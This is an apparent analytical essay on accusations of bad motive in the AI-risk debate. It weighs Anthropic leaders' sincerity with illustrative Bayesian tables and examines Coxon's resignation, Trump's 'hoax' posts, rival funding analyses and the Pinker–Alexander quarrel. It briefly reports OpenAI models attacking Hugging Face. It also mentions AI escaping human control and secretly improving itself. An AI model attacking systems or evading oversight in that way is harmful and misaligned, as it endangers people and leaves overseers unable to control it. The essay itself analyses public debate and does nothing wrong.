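The table below gives the probability of each piece of evidence under three explanations. The numbers are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. The last column is for the explanation that Anthropic's leaders believe the warnings and would say the same things at the same times even if they gained nothing by it.

| Evidence | They do not believe it | They believe it and use it | They believe it and would say it anyway |
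|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei discussed the danger before he had a company | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Staff left at a cost to themselves and repeated the warning | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Warnings grew louder before the share sale | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| The proposals mostly suit Anthropic | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Anthropic did not slow down alone | 90% | 90% | 75% |

Dividing each of the first two columns by the last gives the likelihood ratios. For "they do not believe it", their product is

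(0.10 ÷ 0.60) × (0.30 ÷ 0.50) × (0.80 ÷ 0.50) × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) × (0.90 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.29

For "they believe it and use it", it is

1 × 1 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.2 ≈ 2.9

A reader who began with even odds between lying and the innocent explanation should now put lying at about 22%. One who began with even odds between using the belief and the innocent explanation should put using it at about 74%. If all three explanations started out equally likely, lying would end at about 7%, using the belief at about 69% and the innocent explanation at about 24%.

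Alexander's evidence, in the first two rows, makes lying considerably less likely. It doesn't affect the milder charge that people use a sincere belief for profit, because those people would also have held the belief in 2013. He is therefore too quick to call every version of the accusation clearly false. Critics make the opposite mistake when they cite the share sale as proof that Amodei is lying, since the last three rows fit a sincere believer with commercial sense just as well.

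The last three rows may also overlap, because a company protecting its lead would probably do all three things together. Counting them as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.6 lowers the probability of lying to about 14% and of using the belief to about 62%. The result for lying depends most on the first row. If a person with no real fear of AI had a 30% chance of joining such discussions in 2013 and 2017, instead of 10%, the probability of lying would be 46% with the other figures unchanged. The result may also differ between executives. Karpf, for instance, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't believe Altman or Musk is.

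If the milder charge is true, Anthropic is like a roofer who sincerely thinks a roof is about to collapse and also makes money by saying so. A house buyer should have someone else inspect the roof and be especially careful about the roofer's price and choice of repair. Similarly, a reader should discount the timing and volume of Anthropic's warnings and look closely at who would gain from its proposals. To judge the size of the danger, the reader can use estimates from researchers outside the companies instead.

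### The mirror charge

Other critics accuse AI company staff of the opposite bias. They say that owning shares in the company leads them to give lower estimates of the danger than they otherwise would.

Amodei has an obvious motive to believe that AI can be built safely. He wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, so his company's existence depends on his continuing to believe that it can. He also has personal reasons for hope, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. A missing argument is a reason to doubt the conclusion, but haste or a wish to reassure the public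 could explain the omission as well as his shares in Anthropic could.

Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10%. The State of AI reports that he also said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Staff who were hiding their fears to protect the share price would not say this in public a few weeks before a filing. But his candour can't rule out a smaller, sincere bias.

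Critics can use Amodei's own estimate to argue either that his shares lead him to understate the risk or that he exaggerates it for profit. In 2017 he said that people should take the destruction of humanity seriously "at the very least as a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. He has since put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. If his estimate rose while his fortune grew, that would weaken the claim that his shares pushed it down. A critic who thinks he warns for profit would see the rise as confirmation. Because the two charges predict opposite errors, each critic has to say what Amodei would have told people if he owned no shares.

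Company-funded medical studies tend to favour their sponsors, which gives some support to the opposite charge, that financial interest leads AI company staff to understate the danger. But staff may also give low estimates because people who worry less are more likely to join, or because they know more about the technology. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against bias by comparing the estimates of colleagues with large and small shareholdings, or the same people's estimates before and after they join a company or sell their shares. Nor has anyone tested whether staff give the same estimates anonymously as in public, or whether their forecasts about danger, as opposed to AI's abilities, turn out too low.

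Anthropic's share sale will let staff sell their shares on a public market, which will make it much easier to compare their estimates before and after they sell. Researchers would need to collect the first round of estimates before then.

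## How accusations about motive have changed the debate

People used to argue mostly on forums about why others do or don't fear AI. When Jessica Taylor blamed short AI timelines on funding in 2019, and Valentine blamed alarm on old pain in 2022, readers replied with counterexamples and ideas for tests. In September 2026 the president of the United States told the public that the fear was a hoax. The spread of these accusations is much easier to document than how they have affected people's beliefs.

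### How "doomer" became a political word

More than 30,000 people signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause for six months. Researchers who worked on AI's present harms objected that it gave too much attention to speculative ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the stereotypes that grew out of such quarrels, called "Ethics" and "Alignment", and collects what each camp said about the other's integrity. Some critics in the Ethics camp said that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in any other way. They also called extinction a "wishful worry", because it would be nice to have such a remote problem instead of the ones people have now. Some people in the Alignment camp dismissed concern about present harms as an argument about status, or as political "pet issues".

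Bristow and colleagues think that one of the main real differences between the camps is how likely each thinks AI is to escape human control. They add that this disagreement affects whether people assume their opponents are acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has to explain why intelligent people keep warning about it, and a hidden motive is an easy explanation. The accusations may therefore be a result of the disagreement rather than its cause.

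The word "doomer" originally described an opinion. Ough uses it for people who argue that AI has a high risk of causing extinction. Others use it more broadly. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks has described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Even Amodei, whom opponents call a doomer, warned his readers against "doomerism". The word can now refer to a high estimate of the risk, a gloomy temperament or membership of a political network, so evidence that someone has the first can easily seem like evidence of the others. These examples don't show how much more common the word has become since 2023.

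### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that his argument was more specific than most summaries of it. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, not that it was fake, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

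Coxon's posts had received 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston. Johnston also cites Blue Rose Research polling, which suggested that public attention to AI had grown more in a week than in the past year. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described repercussions far beyond the industry.

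Coxon probably did not cause all of this. People had been worrying for weeks about the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, and in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed slowing down. Amodei's essay also came out four days after the resignation, and Altman and Musk soon backed his call.

Suspicion of Coxon spread almost as fast. The researcher Parker Thayer checked who had shared the posts in the first few minutes and found the accounts of well-known pessimists. Ough reports that Thayer called the affair the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer also thought it convenient that Coxon had come forward so close to the release of a radical AI bill.

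Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, makes a similar charge. Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, at first more or less believed that Coxon was a programmer frightened by his own work. He then concluded that Coxon had been a doomer before joining either company. He says Coxon chose his timing with the support of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety donors. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

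The early sharing is weak evidence of a plan. People who fear extinction would share such a post within minutes if they had agreed to, but also if they followed Coxon and liked what he wrote. Messages from before the resignation would be much better evidence. A campaigner who plans his publicity may still be telling the truth.

If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon did not become afraid at the company, so his resignation is weaker evidence about what people learn inside the companies. But that history would also make it harder to argue that he invented the fear when he resigned. Goertzel says that, in the usual story, Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which would be further evidence that he was sincere.

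### President Trump calls it a hoax

On 14 September President Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his first campaign's links with Russia. He called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

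The same day, Trump telephoned a conference in Los Angeles, interrupting an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to assure thousands of executives and investors that the robots would not take over. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". A week later, Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that he was making the same case again.

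A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump was accusing people of lying. As his main argument, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if the rules would ruin Anthropic, Amodei was speaking against his own interest, which normally makes a speaker more believable.

Sacks's explanation assumes the opposite, because he thinks Anthropic wants rules that will protect it from competition. He and his co-hosts on the "All-In" podcast have also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and with the threat from open-source AI. Different people may have different motives, but the same rules can't both bankrupt Anthropic and make it richer. Trump and Sacks agree that the warnings are insincere but disagree about why.

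### Who pays for each side

Tyler Johnston's analysis for the publication Model Republic is the most detailed attempt to trace the backlash. Using AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts spreading the case against safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law could replace regulation. All nine had been around for a long time, but their use rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

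Johnston traces much of this activity to an overlapping group of accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and political organisations that oppose regulation. They include Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political work. His evidence for an industry push is structured much like Thayer's evidence for a safety campaign.

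| | Thayer on safety advocates | Johnston on their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Two large donors to AI safety also invest in Anthropic | An investor in AI also funds groups that oppose regulation |
| Behaviour | Pessimists shared Coxon's posts within minutes | Attacks on safety advocates rose after Coxon resigned |
| What he infers | A planned campaign to help Democrats regulate AI | An industry push to prevent regulation |
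| A more innocent explanation | People share posts that they agree with | People argue back when their opponents get attention |

Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his analysis can't show what share of all critics have links to the industry. Suppose that 2,000 accounts criticised safety advocates and 40 of them, or 2%, had such links. If those 40 posted far more than the rest, a researcher who picked the 50 busiest accounts might find that 20 had links and conclude that 40% of the backlash came from the industry. That figure could fairly describe the most active accounts, but not all 2,000 critics.

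The rise in September doesn't show coordination either, since almost everyone posted more about AI that month. It would help to know whether the same accounts had reacted as quickly to other big stories, and whether attacks on the AI companies rose by as much.

Johnston is also a party to the dispute, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to take safety more seriously. To his credit, he reports evidence that doesn't fit an industry campaign. Some of the most active critics, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, have no known links to the industry, and a few on the left dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

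The critics' case about money is stronger than Thayer's theory about Coxon. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, partly funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Between them, the two funds helped to pay for AI Impacts' survey and the eight-week study of sceptics and worried researchers, so a good deal of the evidence on expert opinion about extinction depends on money from donors who think the subject is important.

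Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested in Anthropic to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. Their shares are a real conflict of interest, but one that doesn't fit Thayer's accusation well. He says the campaign aims to regulate AI "into oblivion", which would presumably wipe out much of the shares' value. If they want that anyway, they must care about something more than the money, most likely the danger of AI.

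### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on 20 September, telling him he had done enough calling people like Alexander "paranoid and preposterous". In another post, Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Being male would not explain pessimism about AI well, since most of the best-known optimists are also men.

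Pinker declined, replying in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that formal debates are a bad way to find the truth because they reward clever insults and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any offence and said that he admired Alexander and had never called him names. He still thought most doomer scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle whether he had passed on other people's remarks about men and lifestyles, which readers can check in his posts.

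His letter also made four arguments. One was his theory that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. He added that such a system can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

Alexander answered in October. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonourable. He promised to address the arguments first and Pinker's honour afterwards.

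He replied to the argument about intelligence that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He said that future models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just short of human level. He cited studies of rats, primates and birds in which animals that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and said that AI models show the same pattern. This is a good answer to the claim that a system's abilities have little to do with one another, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, because even a system that is good at everything may have to wait months for the result of a drug trial.

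Alexander also concluded from Pinker's mistaken forecasts that Pinker was "just being stubborn". Pinker might equally have kept his theory because he still finds it convincing.

Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November, titling his first section "Really? Really?" after the taunt Alexander had imagined delivering on stage. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in the novelist's voice, covers the rest of the quarrel. Pinker dismissed Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points", which again attributes an opinion to a feeling. He also argued that AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply protects against disaster. Alexander thinks people will hand control of that supply to the machines. Neither man's character has any bearing on this disagreement, which is about how people will behave.

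The two men also disagree about whether an AI could suffer. Alexander pointed to a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that is associated with pain, and compared sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Pinker called concern for a machine's suffering "depraved". Neither the comparison with surgeons nor the word "depraved" helps a reader decide whether the pattern has anything to do with feeling.

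Robbins noticed that the two agree on a good deal. Both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Neither wants to ban it, though Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research fails to make them safe. According to the scorecard, the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about.

The personal charges did not prevent an exchange of arguments, and they may have started it. Pinker wrote his most detailed reply after Alexander's harshest letter. But both men are professional writers who had already argued about AI in 2022 and had large audiences waiting for their replies. Someone with less standing might have stopped replying.

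### Attempts to leave motives out

Many people had treated "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" as opposites. In late 2025, contributors to both published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do more or less everything people can, and that if such AI arrived soon, it would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody yet knew how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should be able to detect a company's AI rapidly improving itself in secret.

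The statement narrowed and clarified the disagreement. The remaining questions were mainly when such AI will arrive and how quickly its effects will spread, which evidence can help to answer. Neither group gave up its position. The "AI 2027" forecasters still expect very powerful AI within a few years, and in November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still arguing that people and organisations will determine the pace of change. The statement also had no obvious effect on the accusations of the following autumn. People willing to write a joint statement with their opponents were probably not making most of the accusations.

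Philosophers have also tried rebuilding arguments without asking who believes them or why. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues did this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) for three arguments they found mainly in newspapers and blogs. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics often express this as an accusation about technology companies' motives. Swoboda and colleagues turned it into a claim about effects, for example that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by increasing investment in AI and letting executives dominate policy discussions.

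Each step can then be checked. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Even if fear attracted investment, some of the money might pay for work on present harms.

One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so a suspicious reader could accuse him of defending his employer's cause. But the premises are written out, so the reader can look directly for a mistake in the argument. One limitation of the method is that a paper about effects would not reveal whether a company had tried to distract people and failed.

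### Hardened camps, silence and policy

Bristow and colleagues worry about sorting, in which people's opinions divide them into two opposed groups with few in between. Political scientists have found that sorting makes conflicts more likely to escalate. It also leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who can explain one group's views to the other because nobody expects them to share those views. This is a good reason for concern, but the evidence comes mostly from research on other conflicts. Bristow and colleagues did not measure whether accusations about motive had driven people in AI further apart.

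The dispute became more partisan in the autumn of 2026. Trump blamed Democrats for the panic, and most of the members of Congress who called for action after Coxon's resignation were Democrats. But Musk called the reaction to Coxon a "psy op" and within days backed Amodei's call to slow down. He might have changed his mind, or he might distrust the people raising the alarm and still accept part of what they say. Either way, making the accusation did not commit him to opposing a slowdown.

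To measure the effect, a researcher could show people the same warning about AI, tell a random half of them that critics call its author a paid alarmist, and offer everyone the full argument to read. If fewer people in that half chose to read it, that would be evidence that such accusations make people less open to argument. If that half gave a lower estimate of the risk, the result would be harder to interpret, because learning about someone's pay can be a good reason to trust them a little less.

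Bristow and colleagues report that companies have penalised some researchers for raising concerns about present harms, and that some researchers who warn about catastrophe also complain of social and professional punishment. Yet Amodei and others spoke more openly after the attacks on Coxon began. Their openness doesn't show that nobody was frightened, because we would not hear from people who decided to keep quiet. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had recently held back an opinion about AI risk, in either direction, and what they were afraid of.

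The accusations are also hard to connect to any change in policy. Basu says Trump supported faster AI development from the start, and his administration had opposed AI regulation long before he called the danger a hoax. In September he changed only his explanation of why other people disagreed. Johnston thinks the backlash won over several politicians, but they may have opposed regulation already and found a new way to say so. Congress appeared deadlocked when Trump wrote his posts, and it could easily have remained so without them.

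### The case for exposing interests

Reporting who pays whom can still be a public service. Most voters can't judge whether a training method will keep an AI under control, so they have good reason to want to know that a donor to AI safety owns part of Anthropic, or that an investor in AI pays for campaigns against regulation. People seldom volunteer such facts, and opponents have the strongest motive to find them. Thayer and Johnston both found facts that a careful reader should consider.

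Problems arise when people move from reporting financial links to guessing at motives. Anyone can check the statement "Moskovitz funds safety groups and owns shares in Anthropic", and it is as useful to people who trust him as to people who don't. "Coxon resigned as part of a publicity operation" is a guess about what several people intended. Readers who accept the first statement often accept the second too, particularly when both appear in the same post. A journalist can guard against this by publishing the financial links separately, with amounts and dates, and by saying what further evidence the guess would need.

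Exposing interests is also misleading when it covers only one side. Thayer traced the funding of the safety groups, and Johnston mapped the accounts of their critics. A reader who had seen only one of these investigations would probably conclude that only the side it covered had interests influencing its arguments.
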